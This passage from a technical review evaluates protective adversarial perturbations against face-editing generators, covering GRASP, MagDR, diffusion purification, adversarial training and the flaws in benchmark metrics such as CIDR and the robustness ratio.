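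Their ablation partly supports choosing the location carefully. According to the paper, the perturbation also spread over smooth areas when they removed the ResNet50 map. PSNR fell to 37.6 decibels, meaning about 70% more squared change, while the success rate barely changed, at 80.0%. They did not test the method without the texture codes, so the benefit may come from the attention map alone.

The paper calls the method robust but contains no test under JPEG, blur, resizing or any other transformation. Placing a perturbation in textured areas doesn't make it coarse. If the network fills hair with equally fine changes, shrinking the photo will average them away along with the hair's own detail. The approach could still help an owner hide a stronger low-frequency pattern, but the network would have to be trained with such transformations included.

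### GRASP: fewer visible changes at low frequencies

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (Li and colleagues, October 2025), which reported the SimSwap results above, proposes GRASP. Like PGD, GRASP starts from the photo and takes steps along a gradient, but it optimises for three goals at once: a large difference between the normal and the disrupted edit, high structural similarity between the protected photo and the original, and little change at low frequencies. For the last goal, it uses a wavelet transform to split the photo into one coarse band and three bands of fine detail, and penalises changes to the coarse band.

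These goals often pull a pixel in opposite directions. When the gradients for two goals conflict, GRASP removes the conflicting part of each, as AEGIS does. For gradients p and q with a negative inner product, the corrected p is

p′ = p − (p·q / ‖q‖²) · q

Suppose a photo has only two pixel values, and the change p = (3, 1) would increase the damage to the edit while q = (−1, 1) would improve visual quality. Their inner product is −2 and the squared length of q is 2, so p′ = p − (−2/2)q = (2, 2). A small step along p′ still increases the damage but no longer lowers the visual quality. GRASP corrects q in the same way and adds the two corrected changes with chosen weights.

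The printed formulas need correcting before anyone implements them. As written, the update would reduce the damage to the edit and increase the low-frequency change. The printed algorithm also smooths the protected photo itself at every step, which would visibly blur the portrait and could hardly produce the high similarity scores reported. The smoothing probably applies only to the copy passed to the generator, as in the work of Ruiz and colleagues.

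The table compares the methods on 100 CelebA portraits without any processing. PSNR again measures how close the protected photo is to the original, and an increase of 3 decibels means the squared difference is halved.

| Generator | White-blur: success | White-blur: PSNR | Anti-Forgery: success | Anti-Forgery: PSNR | GRASP: success | GRASP: PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100% | 34.2 | 100% | 42.9 | 100% | 39.8 |
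| AttGAN | 74.0% | 33.6 | 14.5% | 36.9 | 76.2% | 38.2 |
| HiSD | 100% | 35.5 | 100% | 34.9 | 100% | 41.5 |
| SimSwap | 90% | 35.0 | 26% | 39.3 | 96% | 39.6 |

GRASP matches or beats White-blur's success rate on all four generators with much smaller changes to the photo. Anti-Forgery makes the smallest changes on StarGAN, but not on the other generators.

In an ablation on StarGAN, maximising the damage alone gave 100% success and a PSNR of 34.2. Adding both penalties for visible change, without correcting the gradients, raised PSNR to 44.2 but cut success to 24.8%. The correction restored 100% success, but PSNR dropped to 39.8, so the perturbation's squared size almost tripled. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' claim that the correction improves quality and protection at the same time. The full method gives better quality than maximising the damage alone, but success stays at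 100% and the mean L² difference falls from 0.504 to 0.465. Weaker penalties might have achieved a similar compromise without the correction.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they tested their method after processing. These are the success rates on StarGAN:

| Blur | White-blur | Anti-Forgery | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 3 by 3 pixels | 100% | 3.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian, 7 by 7 pixels | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
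| Average, 3 by 3 pixels | 100% | 17.2% | 100% |
| Average, 5 by 5 pixels | 57.4% | 0.4% | 26.0% |
| Average, 7 by 7 pixels | 49.8% | 1.6% | 27.6% |

The Gaussian tests are probably mild. White-blur's mean damage hardly changes between windows of 3 by 3 and 7 by 7 pixels, which suggests that σ stayed the same and the larger windows added almost no blur. GRASP was also designed to withstand Gaussian blur. Under stronger averaging, which it wasn't designed to withstand, it protects only about half as many photos as White-blur. The gap is smaller on SimSwap, where GRASP prevents 64% of swaps and White-blur 82% after averaging over 5 by 5 pixels.

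Li and colleagues also rotated the photos by 45 to 180 degrees, and all six methods they compared scored 100% at every angle, including one that had disrupted only 98.8% of the unrotated photos. The rotation itself probably counts as disruption, either because the outputs are compared with edits of the upright photos or because StarGAN handles tilted faces badly.

GRASP's experiments did not include JPEG compression or resizing, where its penalty on low frequencies is likely to matter more. The penalty discourages changes to the coarse wavelet band, which holds roughly the patterns longer than 4 pixels. These are the patterns that remain when an editor halves a photo's width and height. Only GRASP's preparation for blur encourages changes to them.

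## Deliberate removal and generators trained to resist

An editor whose output is distorted may suspect a perturbation and try to remove it. Blur and compression discard fine detail whether or not it belongs to the photo, while restoration methods try to remove only the perturbation. An editor with enough data and computing power can also train a generator that is harder to disrupt.

### How reconstruction removes a perturbation

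A network trained to restore pictures learns what skin, hair and eyes usually look like, and it tends to produce images that match. PGD optimizes a perturbation to affect the generator, without making it resemble skin or hair. The restoration network therefore tends to remove the perturbation as damage and replace it with ordinary texture.

The restored photo is never quite identical to the original. If R is the restoration method,

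R(x + δ) = x + e

where e contains whatever is left of the perturbation plus the method's own mistakes. The edit then changes by about Je instead of Jδ. The owner chose δ so that the generator would amplify it, but nobody chose e in this way. Restoration can therefore repair the edit even if e is as large as δ.

*Fragile by Design*, a 2025 paper on personalised image generation, distinguishes traditional filters from adversarial purification, which relies on what a pretrained diffusion model has learned about images. Purification adds noise that masks the perturbation, and the model then removes both. More noise removes the perturbation more thoroughly but may also change the person's face.

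### MagDR

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *MagDR*, combined restoration with a detector that looks for signs of a perturbation in the edited picture.

MagDR's detector makes two checks. The first compares changes across parts of the face. An instruction to change hair colour should affect the hair most, so larger changes elsewhere are suspicious. The second runs the generator on several processed copies of the photo. The edits should be similar if the photo is unperturbed, but a perturbation may survive in only some copies and make the edits differ. If the detector finds a perturbation, MagDR uses the same two checks to guide the restoration of individual parts of the face, then tests the result again. It doesn't need the unperturbed original to do this.

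Chen and colleagues tested MagDR on CycleGAN, StarGAN and GANimation with perturbations from PGD and from C&W. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed perturbations and false alarms and is 1 at best, was between 0.92 and 1.00. The highest score for any earlier detector was 0.89. They also compared the edits of restored photos with normal edits:

| Method | PSNR of the edit | Structural similarity of the edit |
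|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 28.1 | 0.68 |
| Adversarial training and blur | 28.3 | 0.69 |
| JPEG | 30.1 | 0.82 |
| Super-resolution | 31.4 | 0.86 |
| MagDR | 33.5 | 0.88 |

MagDR has the best scores, but JPEG compression alone repairs most of the damage. The image owners in this comparison did not design their perturbations to survive any processing, so the results are weak evidence about perturbations computed with EOT.

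Chen and colleagues also let the owner optimise against the detector. The detector's F1 score fell as the owner ran more optimisation steps, but by less than other detectors' scores did. They did not report the same test for the restoration. They recommend restoration operations without usable derivatives, because PGD cannot optimise through them directly. This may not stop the owner, who can approximate the missing derivatives, as in the work on JPEG.

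They expected owners to respond with perturbations that cause more "natural" changes, since meaningless patterns in the output are easy to detect. Perturbations that target identity in face swapping may already do this, because a detector that looks for visual faults has less to find in a flawless picture of the wrong person.

### Anti-Forgery after MagDR

Wang and colleagues compared Anti-Forgery with PGD before and after restoration by MagDR, measuring squared error on the scale from 0 to 255:

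| Measure | PGD | PGD after MagDR | Anti-Forgery | Anti-Forgery after MagDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the photo | 29.8 | 29.5 | 27.9 | 88.3 |
| Mean squared error of the edit | 4,117 | 85 | 6,795 | 1,084 |
| PSNR of the edit | 15.0 | 30.8 | 13.1 | 20.8 |
| Structural similarity of the edit | 0.604 | 0.892 | 0.522 | 0.819 |

MagDR removes 98% of the squared damage from PGD and 84% of the damage from Anti-Forgery. Anti-Forgery therefore loses most of its effect, but its remaining damage is almost 13 times that of PGD. Wang and colleagues overstate this result in concluding that MagDR "failed" against their perturbation.

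The PGD columns fit the explanation of reconstruction given above. The restored photo differs from the original as much as the protected photo did, but the generator edits it almost normally. MagDR has replaced the perturbation with errors of the same size that the generator barely amplifies.

MagDR triples the photo's error for Anti-Forgery. The remains of the perturbation are unlikely to explain this increase alone, so MagDR probably added errors of its own, which may account for some of the damage to the edit. If the generator amplified all the remaining errors as weakly as it does after PGD, the edit's error would be about 255. The measured error is 1,084, which suggests that part of the perturbation survives, although the generator may also respond differently to errors in colour. Running MagDR on unprotected photos would show how much damage it causes by itself, but the paper doesn't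 report this test.

The table also gives no success rates. On the scale from −1 to 1, an error of 1,084 corresponds to an L² difference of about 0.067, only slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Many individual edits could fall below the threshold.

Wang and colleagues ran their own reproduction of MagDR. They checked the details with MagDR's developers, and the name Zhikai Chen appears on both papers, so a serious mistake is unlikely. But an editor who knows about Anti-Forgery could adapt MagDR to colour perturbations. Wang and colleagues did not do this, so the 1,084 does not measure how well the perturbation would work against such an editor.

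### Newer restoration methods

*Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (Sun, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests Anti-Forgery and DF-RAP on StarGAN with 100 portraits. It uses three diffusion-based purification methods (DiffPure, GridPure and FreqPure) and its own method, TIP-RSR, which combines ordinary processing with existing restoration networks. The table shows the results for DF-RAP. A high PSNR means the edit is close to normal, or the restored photo is close to the original.

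| Processing | PSNR of the edit | PSNR of the photo | Seconds per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | – | – |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 16.4 | – | – |
| Halving width and height | 25.6 | – | – |
| JPEG, then halving | 27.4 | – | – |
| DiffPure | 25.9 | 28.0 | 17 |
| GridPure | 14.7 | 26.1 | 408 |
| FreqPure | 26.3 | 28.9 | 76 |
| TIP-RSR | 26.7 | 31.2 | 1.3 |

DiffPure removes about 95% of DF-RAP's squared damage, while GridPure removes only about a third. Sun and colleagues suggest that purification without specific knowledge of faces may struggle to remove such perturbations, but this does not explain why the more general DiffPure succeeds. GridPure may retain more of the perturbation because it purifies the picture in overlapping patches and blends the result with its input, but the paper doesn't test this.

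Compressing the image as a JPEG and then halving its size repairs the edit slightly better than any of the purification methods. DF-RAP is designed to withstand a social network's compression, and much of its effect survives JPEG alone, but halving the image size removes most of it. The main benefit of TIP-RSR over simple shrinking is therefore that the editor keeps a full-size photo.

The results for Anti-Forgery are less informative because its perturbation was probably much weaker in Sun and colleagues' set-up, which left little for purification to remove. Edits of images protected with Anti-Forgery already had a PSNR of 23.9 before any processing, compared with 5.3 in the StarGAN tests by Wang and colleagues. Baek and colleagues also found that Anti-Forgery severely damaged StarGAN's output.

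Editors may not need a method designed for purification. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose image models on UnGANable, which protects against GAN inversion (the search for an internal code that reproduces a face). They measured how often the reproduced face matched the protected person, using only photos that UnGANable had protected successfully.

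| Processing | Faces that match the person |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| DiffPure | 48% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 63% |
| Best openly available image model | 78% |

Smoothing again does better than DiffPure. The general-purpose model adds another 15 percentage points, and Pleimling and colleagues say people with little skill could use it.

### Can the owner prepare for purification?

An image owner can account for purification when computing the perturbation, just as EOT accounts for blur. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) takes a similar approach with AntiPure, which adds guidance to resist purification. The paper reports that AntiPure remains effective after diffusion-based purification, but the method requires white-box access and protects against customised diffusion models, not GANs.

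Pleimling and colleagues had less success. They included their image model in the calculation for two kinds of protection, and the model still removed the resulting perturbations easily. A better optimisation might have worked. But if a purifier reliably replaces anything that ordinary photos don't contain, a surviving perturbation has to look like part of the photo. It would have to alter the face or its colours believably, and people might notice a change large enough to ruin the edit.

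### Training the generator to resist

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive by showing it perturbed inputs during training. Ruiz and colleagues adapted the method, which Mądry and colleagues had used for classifiers, to StarGAN. The ordinary adversarial loss for a photo x and an instruction c is

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x, c)))]

In the first version of adversarial training, only the generator receives perturbed photos:

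E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x + δ, c)))]

The generator now has to produce a realistic edit even when the photo contains a perturbation. The second version also perturbs both kinds of picture that the discriminator receives:

E[log D(x + δ₁)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x + δ₂, c) + δ₃))]

Here δ₁ perturbs the real photo, δ₂ the generator's input, and δ₃ the generator's output before it reaches the discriminator. Training the discriminator on perturbed pictures may help because the generator learns from the discriminator's gradients. If tiny changes can mislead the discriminator, the generator may learn to produce those changes instead of better edits. Ruiz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

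The training perturbations used ten PGD steps and a budget of 0.1, twice the budget in the tests below. The table gives results for ten steps of I-FGSM on StarGAN. The owner knew the retrained generator's parameters and the exact blur.

| StarGAN training | Blur before editing | Outputs disrupted | Mean L² difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 100% | 1.011 |
| Ordinary | yes | 89.6% | 0.138 |
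| Generator only | no | 96.0% | 0.183 |
| Generator and discriminator | no | 87.6% | 0.138 |
| Generator only | yes | 63.2% | 0.100 |
| Generator and discriminator | yes | 36.8% | 0.062 |

Joint training alone helps the editor about as much as blur alone, which requires no training. Together, they reduce the success rate to 36.8%. PGD gives almost the same result, 37.2%.

The 36.8% could be too low for an actual owner, because ten steps may not be enough to find the best perturbation. Even 20 were too few for GANimation. It could also be too high, because an owner usually wouldn't have the parameters of a privately retrained generator and would have to compute the perturbation on the published StarGAN and hope that it transfers. Ruiz and colleagues did not test that case.

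### The cost in image quality

Adversarial training helps the editor only if the generator still makes convincing edits. A generator that is insensitive to small changes in its input may also be insensitive to fine facial detail. For example, a generator that returned the same grey picture for every photo would be impossible to disrupt because its output never changed, but it would be useless for editing.

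Ruiz and colleagues do not report the image quality of their retrained StarGAN. Their success rates don't measure it either, because they depend on the difference between two edits. If the retrained generator makes weaker or blurrier edits, that difference can shrink without any gain in useful robustness.

In the MagDR comparison, adversarial training with blur reached a structural similarity of only 0.69, compared with 0.82 for JPEG. This is indirect evidence that retraining may degrade a generator's output, but the low score could also come from the blur or from disruption that remained. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare the ordinary and retrained generators on unprotected photos, with and without blur.

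Restoration also reduces image quality. According to Sun and colleagues, photos purified with DiffPure tend to look too smooth and lose fine detail. TIP-RSR preserves more of the photo. An editor who wants a small picture for social media may accept either result, but one who needs a close-up that survives scrutiny can tolerate less loss.

### The editor can choose later

Pleimling and colleagues point out that the owner has "only one chance" to protect a photo. Once someone has saved a copy, the owner cannot improve its perturbation, but the editor can wait for a better restoration method or generator. The editor can also see whether an attempt worked and try again, normally without the owner learning of the failed attempts. GridPure failed against DF-RAP, but three other methods repaired the edits, so the photos were still not safe.

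Newer generators may weaken old perturbations even if nobody designs them to. Baek and colleagues tested PGD on DiffAE, a diffusion model that edits faces, with different numbers of denoising steps. The mean squared difference in the output fell from 0.120 with 10 steps to 0.038 with 20 and 0.019 with 200. They warn that "static defenses may become obsolete" as generators develop.

The timing matters less for photos that are sensitive only for a short period. If misuse of a picture would matter mainly during an election campaign, for example, a perturbation that works for a month may be enough. But a portrait that identifies someone for decades needs protection against tools that do not exist yet.

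### Raising the cost and stopping casual misuse

Imperfect protection may still be worthwhile if it makes misuse slower or harder. Someone who tries an editing app once, gets a broken face and gives up has not harmed the person in the photo. The extra work could also matter to someone who edits photos in bulk. At the speeds Sun and colleagues measured on a single graphics processor, purifying 100,000 photos would take about 20 days with DiffPure but only about 35 hours with TIP-RSR.

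A delay of seconds or minutes hardly hinders an editor interested in one particular person. Casual users may not notice the protection, because an app that shrinks every photo before editing could automatically remove much of a perturbation like DF-RAP's. The argument is most convincing when the app runs a generator that the owner prepared for and does little other processing.

Weak protection can also do harm if it persuades people to publish photos they would otherwise have kept private. Baek and colleagues consider an illusion of protection more dangerous than openly reporting the weaknesses. None of these experiments measured how owners and editors behave, so they can't show whether perturbations prevent more misuse than they encourage.

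## Testing whether the protection holds

Whether a perturbation counts as surviving depends heavily on which generators the developers used, how they processed the photo and what they counted as damage. Baek and colleagues reviewed 14 protection methods and found robustness tests for only seven. Six of those seven covered JPEG compression and five covered Gaussian blur, but only one each covered resizing and reconstruction.

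### A test procedure

A fair test settles the following points in order, starting before anyone measures the damage to an edit:

1. Fix the visibility of the perturbation. Two methods with the same budget can change a photo by different amounts, so adjust each one until the protected photos are equally close to the originals. Then let people compare the pictures at full size.
2. Choose the generators. Include the one for which the owner computed the perturbation, several with other architectures and at least one diffusion model.
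3. Process the photos in ways the owner did not include in the calculation. Start from full-size photos and include sequences such as cropping, shrinking and JPEG compression.
4. Let the editor adapt. Try several kinds of processing on each photo, including a restoration method, and keep the best usable edit.
5. Put the unprotected photo through the same processing and the same generator, and count only the difference between the two results as protection.

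For pixel error, the tester measures the distance between G(t(x + δ)) and G(t(x)), the edited versions of the protected and unprotected photos after the same processing t. For identity similarity, the tester can subtract the protected photo's score from the unprotected photo's.

Yao and colleagues' results for plain PGD on SimSwap show why the subtraction matters. Similarity was 0.363 after geometric changes and 0.521 after blur. Geometric changes also lower the score of an unprotected photo, to 0.438, so the 0.363 alone makes PGD look more robust to them than it is. After subtraction, PGD lowers similarity by 0.075 after geometric changes and 0.008 after blur, compared with 0.342 in unprocessed photos. It therefore keeps about a fifth of its effect after geometric changes and almost none after blur.

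### What the usual measures miss

Pixel error is the mean squared difference between the normal edit and the edit of the protected photo. It doesn't reflect how the difference looks. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, brightening a whole edit by 29 grey levels produces an error of about 0.05 but leaves the picture usable. A ruined mouth that covers 2% of the picture can produce a smaller error.

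Ruiz and colleagues counted a perturbation as successful if it left the output at least 0.05 away from the normal edit. They chose this threshold from a row of StarGAN outputs with increasing damage, in which outputs at or above 0.05 had "very noticeable distortions". The threshold suits StarGAN but can be too high for other models. On GANimation, a perturbation that blocked the edit completely would leave the output only 0.0215 away from the normal edit, so it would count as a failure.

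Success rates also barely distinguish between methods once nearly every output passes this threshold. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, four methods each disrupted 100% of StarGAN's outputs by this threshold, but a face detector found no face in 57% of the outputs for PGD, 55% for Anti-Forgery, 3% for the method of Ruiz and colleagues, and 1% for DF-RAP.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) runs two images through a pretrained network and compares their internal features. It matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel error does. However, damage to either the background or the face raises the score, and the score doesn't measure whether the person is still recognisable.

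Identity similarity measures recognisability but ignores picture quality, so a flawless face swap that shows a stranger counts as a complete success for the protection. In *DeepProtect*, Lee, Back and colleagues (2026) criticise existing identity-based methods for this and add that these methods tend to introduce visible artefacts. The score also depends on the face-recognition network. If the owner computed the perturbation against one network, the tester should measure similarity with another, because the perturbation may exploit a peculiarity of the first.

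The choice of measure can change which attack looks more effective. Baek and colleagues tested Latent Attack, their name for Kos and colleagues' method of disturbing a generator's internal code, on SimSwap. The faces in the disrupted swaps had no measurable similarity to those in the normal swaps, the best result of any method. But none of the outputs reached the pixel threshold of 0.05, compared with 33% for PGD.

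*LEAT* counts a photo as protected if its edit exceeds any one of three thresholds, which are 0.05 for pixel error, 0.6 for identity loss (one minus the similarity) and 0.35 for LPIPS. This catches different ways an edit can fail, but the combined rate doesn't show which occurred. Owners who fear identity theft need a different figure from those who want the edited picture to look visibly broken.

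### The 2026 benchmark

*Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, presented by Baek and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most extensive comparison so far. It covers seven defense methods and eight generators. The main tests use portraits from CelebA-HQ at 256 by 256 pixels.

Five of the methods use the generator's parameters: PGD, the blur-resistant method of Ruiz and colleagues, DF-RAP, Anti-Forgery and Latent Attack. The other two, SCOL and NullSwap, train a network to alter the identity information in a photo and don't need access to the editor's generator. Baek and colleagues wrote their own version of NullSwap from the published description.

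StarGAN, StyleCLIP and DiffAE edit attributes, and the other five generators swap faces. DiffAE, DiffSwap and DiffFace are diffusion models. In the face swaps, the protected photo supplies the identity. The table gives the mean pixel error without any processing.

| Generator | PGD | Ruiz method | DF-RAP | Anti-Forgery | Latent Attack | SCOL | NullSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 1.372 | 0.300 | 0.269 | 1.618 | 0.096 | 0.059 | 0.005 |
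| StyleCLIP | 5.409 | 0.331 | 0.392 | 0.805 | 0.212 | 0.048 | 0.011 |
| pSp-mix | 0.543 | 0.127 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| SimSwap | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| BlendFace | 0.059 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| DiffAE | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| DiffSwap | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
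| DiffFace | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

How well the protection works depends as much on the generator as on the method. Anti-Forgery causes the largest error on StarGAN and the smallest on DiffAE, so testing it only on StarGAN would be very misleading.

The PSNR values show that pixels are scaled from −1 to 1, so the squared error can't exceed 4, yet PGD's reported error on StyleCLIP is 5.409. Baek and colleagues probably measured StyleCLIP's output before limiting it to valid pixel values. The average PSNR corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8, so a few extreme outputs must have raised the mean.

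To compare the methods overall, they average each method's ranks on pixel error, LPIPS, an identity ratio and BRISQUE, which estimates how unnatural a picture looks without comparing it to another. PGD has the best average rank on five generators. Anti-Forgery ranks best on StarGAN, Latent Attack on DiffSwap and NullSwap on DiffFace.

Averaging a method's ranks across metrics avoids adding numbers on different scales, but it ignores how large the differences are. It also gives image damage more weight than identity, because pixel error and LPIPS tend to rise together on face swappers and so in effect count the damage twice. On SimSwap, for example, NullSwap ranks second at hiding identity but fifth of seven overall.

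Baek and colleagues repeated the tests on two other portrait collections, FFHQ and VGGFace2-HQ, and report consistent trends, but there are exceptions. Anti-Forgery's error on DiffAE is 0.002 on CelebA-HQ but 0.027 on FFHQ, and SCOL's error on StarGAN falls from 0.059 on CelebA-HQ to 0.015 on VGGFace2-HQ.

### Unequal visibility

The benchmark doesn't make the perturbations equally visible. For StarGAN, the protected photos have these PSNR values relative to the originals:

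| Method | PSNR of the photo | Typical change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery | 42.5 | 1.9 |
| DF-RAP | 34.9 | 4.6 |
| PGD | 34.8 | 4.6 |
| Ruiz method | 33.3 | 5.5 |
| NullSwap | 30.5 | 7.6 |
| SCOL | 18.6 | 30 |

SCOL's squared change to the photo is about 250 times Anti-Forgery's. The error in the photo itself is 0.062, slightly more than the 0.059 in StarGAN's edit, so StarGAN didn't amplify SCOL's change. The average edit passes the 0.05 threshold only because the owner has already altered the photo by more than that.

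Anti-Forgery has the opposite disadvantage, a small perturbation budget. With a larger one, it would presumably have withstood processing better, as it did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

### The calibrated identity ratio

Every generator changes a face somewhat, even without a perturbation. To separate this from the effect of the protection, Baek and colleagues introduce the calibrated identity ratio (CIDR):

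CIDR = 1 − L(x, G(x)) / L(x, G(x + δ))

L is the identity loss relative to the original photo. Suppose the loss is 0.3 for the normal edit and 0.6 for the edit of the protected photo. CIDR is then 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so half of the total loss comes from the perturbation. CIDR is 0 if the perturbation has no effect, and negative values also count as 0.

| Generator | PGD | Ruiz method | DF-RAP | Anti-Forgery | Latent Attack | SCOL | NullSwap |
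|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.171 | 0.239 | 0.279 |
| StyleCLIP | 0.534 | 0.308 | 0.329 | 0.281 | 0.585 | 0.394 | 0.568 |
| pSp-mix | 0.194 | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.078 | 0.207 | 0.168 | 0.286 |
| SimSwap | 0.441 | 0.382 | 0.371 | 0.294 | 0.614 | 0.352 | 0.511 |
| BlendFace | 0.385 | 0.264 | 0.208 | 0.367 | 0.536 | 0.229 | 0.398 |
| DiffAE | 0.118 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.377 | 0.503 |
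| DiffSwap | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.267 | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| DiffFace | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.691 | 0.412 | 0.563 |

Identity error can be high even when pixel error is low. NullSwap's CIDR of 0.503 is the highest for the DiffAE generator, but its pixel error is only 0.005.

CIDR also corrects a flaw in the more common method, which compares the disrupted edit with the normal edit. By that method, Latent Attack has an identity loss of 0.506 on DiffAE, well above PGD's 0.284. But its CIDR is only 0.012, because the disrupted face is about as close to the original person as the normal edit was. Baek and colleagues attribute the high identity loss mainly to background artefacts.

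The ratio is less suitable for comparing generators. Unrelated faces typically have a similarity near 0, so their identity loss is near 1. If a generator's normal edits have a loss of 0.3, a perturbation that makes the person unrecognisable reaches a CIDR of about 0.7. If the normal edits already have a loss of 0.7, the same result gives a CIDR of only about 0.3. The low values for pSp-mix may therefore partly reflect how poorly the generator preserves faces even without a perturbation.

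### The robustness ratio

Baek and colleagues measure robustness (ROB) as the damage after processing divided by the damage before it:

ROB = L(r, G(T(x + δ))) / L(r, G(x + δ))

T is the processing and r is the reference picture, such as the normal edit. They average this ratio over eight kinds of processing and the same four measures, and cap it at 1.

A ratio by itself doesn't reveal how much protection remains:

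| Case | ROB | Pixel error before processing |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery on StarGAN | 0.625 | 1.618 |
| Ruiz method on StarGAN | 0.850 | 0.300 |
| Anti-Forgery on DiffAE | 0.971 | 0.002 |

Anti-Forgery had practically no effect on DiffAE, so it looks almost perfectly robust there. On StarGAN, JPEG compression at quality 90 reduces the pixel error from 1.618 to 0.0012, a loss of more than 99.9%, even though its score of 0.625 suggests that most of the protection survives.

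This doesn't show in the average because three of the eight settings hardly change the photo. Two add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.003, less than one grey level. The third is a blur labelled σ = 1, which leaves the errors of PGD and Anti-Forgery on StarGAN unchanged to four decimal places. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a blur of that strength reduced Anti-Forgery's damage by 96%. Perhaps the label gives the width of the blur window in pixels, since a window one pixel wide changes nothing. In that case, the blur labelled σ = 3 may also be weaker than its label suggests.

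These three settings alone contribute about 0.375 to every score. BRISQUE adds more, because even an undamaged picture usually has a score above zero.

On DiffSwap, BRISQUE distorts the result in the other direction. PGD shows no loss in pixel error, LPIPS or CIDR, but its robustness score of 0.444 implies that it lost more than half of its effect. The score is low because BRISQUE changes from about +4 before processing to about −5 afterwards, which makes the ratio negative. The DiffSwap figures after processing are doubtful anyway, because Latent Attack's pixel error remains exactly 0.0097 in every setting even though blur reduces its CIDR from 0.267 to 0.051.

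The formula also doesn't include an unprotected photo as a control. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. At the weaker setting, 0.1%, it affects only about 66 pixels in a picture of this size, but it raises NullSwap's error on StarGAN from 0.005 to 0.053, just above the usual threshold. The noise can hardly have made NullSwap ten times as strong, so it must be disturbing StarGAN's output by itself. Adding the same noise to an unprotected photo would have separated the noise's effect from NullSwap's.

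### Results by type of processing

The absolute errors in the paper's appendix are more useful than the averaged ratio. The table gives these errors for StarGAN, and its last two rows cover all eight settings, including the three that barely change the photo.

| Processing | PGD | Ruiz method | DF-RAP | Anti-Forgery | Latent Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.372 | 0.300 | 0.269 | 1.618 | 0.096 |
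| Blur labelled σ = 3 | 0.056 | 0.317 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.334 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 0.3% | 1.204 | 0.248 | 0.226 | 0.479 | 0.107 |
| Average of the eight settings | 0.851 | 0.234 | 0.218 | 0.762 | 0.065 |
| Lowest of the eight settings | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

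PGD has the highest average error, but an editor who can choose the processing would compress the photo at quality 70 and get an almost normal edit. Ruiz and colleagues' method has less than a third of PGD's average error, yet it is the only one of the five whose error stays above 0.05 in every setting. An editor who picks the best processing separately for each photo would do at least as well as the last row suggests.

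DF-RAP does more damage after JPEG at quality 90 than without compression, probably because its calculation includes compression. Blur removes most of its effect.

On SimSwap, CIDR gives a similar picture for the methods that optimise against the generator, but not for the two trained networks:

| Processing | PGD | Ruiz method | DF-RAP | Anti-Forgery | Latent Attack | SCOL | NullSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
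| None | 0.441 | 0.382 | 0.371 | 0.294 | 0.614 | 0.352 | 0.511 |
| Blur labelled σ = 3 | 0.028 | 0.410 | 0.211 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.353 | 0.512 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.229 | 0.388 | 0.393 | 0.011 | 0.396 | 0.351 | 0.511 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.039 | 0.380 | 0.306 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.352 | 0.512 |

Ruiz and colleagues' method is designed to withstand only blur, but it withstands JPEG compression at quality 70 better than DF-RAP does, probably because blur and JPEG compression both remove fine patterns.

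NullSwap and SCOL lose none of their protection. Their larger changes to the photo may explain part of this. Comparing methods whose changes are equally visible would show how much is due to targeting identity.

Even these results cover only mild operations applied one at a time. The benchmark does not test resizing or reconstruction, although halving the photo's size removed most of DF-RAP's effect on StarGAN in tests by Sun and colleagues.

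### Does robustness inevitably reduce disruption?

Baek and colleagues conclude that improving robustness "inevitably" degrades disruption. They base this on DF-RAP and Ruiz and colleagues' method, which withstand processing better than PGD but disrupt less when the photo is left unprocessed. On StarGAN, the pixel error the two methods cause before processing is about a fifth of PGD's. Ruiz and colleagues' method changes the photo more than PGD does, so a fainter perturbation doesn't explain its weaker disruption.

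Yao and colleagues report a counterexample on SimSwap, where their learned mix of transformations protected photos slightly better than PGD when the photos were unprocessed and much better when they were processed. The small advantage disappeared when the researchers prepared only for the wrong categories of transformation.

The word "inevitably" is therefore too strong, although the counterexample comes from one generator and the difference is small. PGD doesn't always find the most damaging perturbation for an unprocessed photo, so it is possible to improve both.

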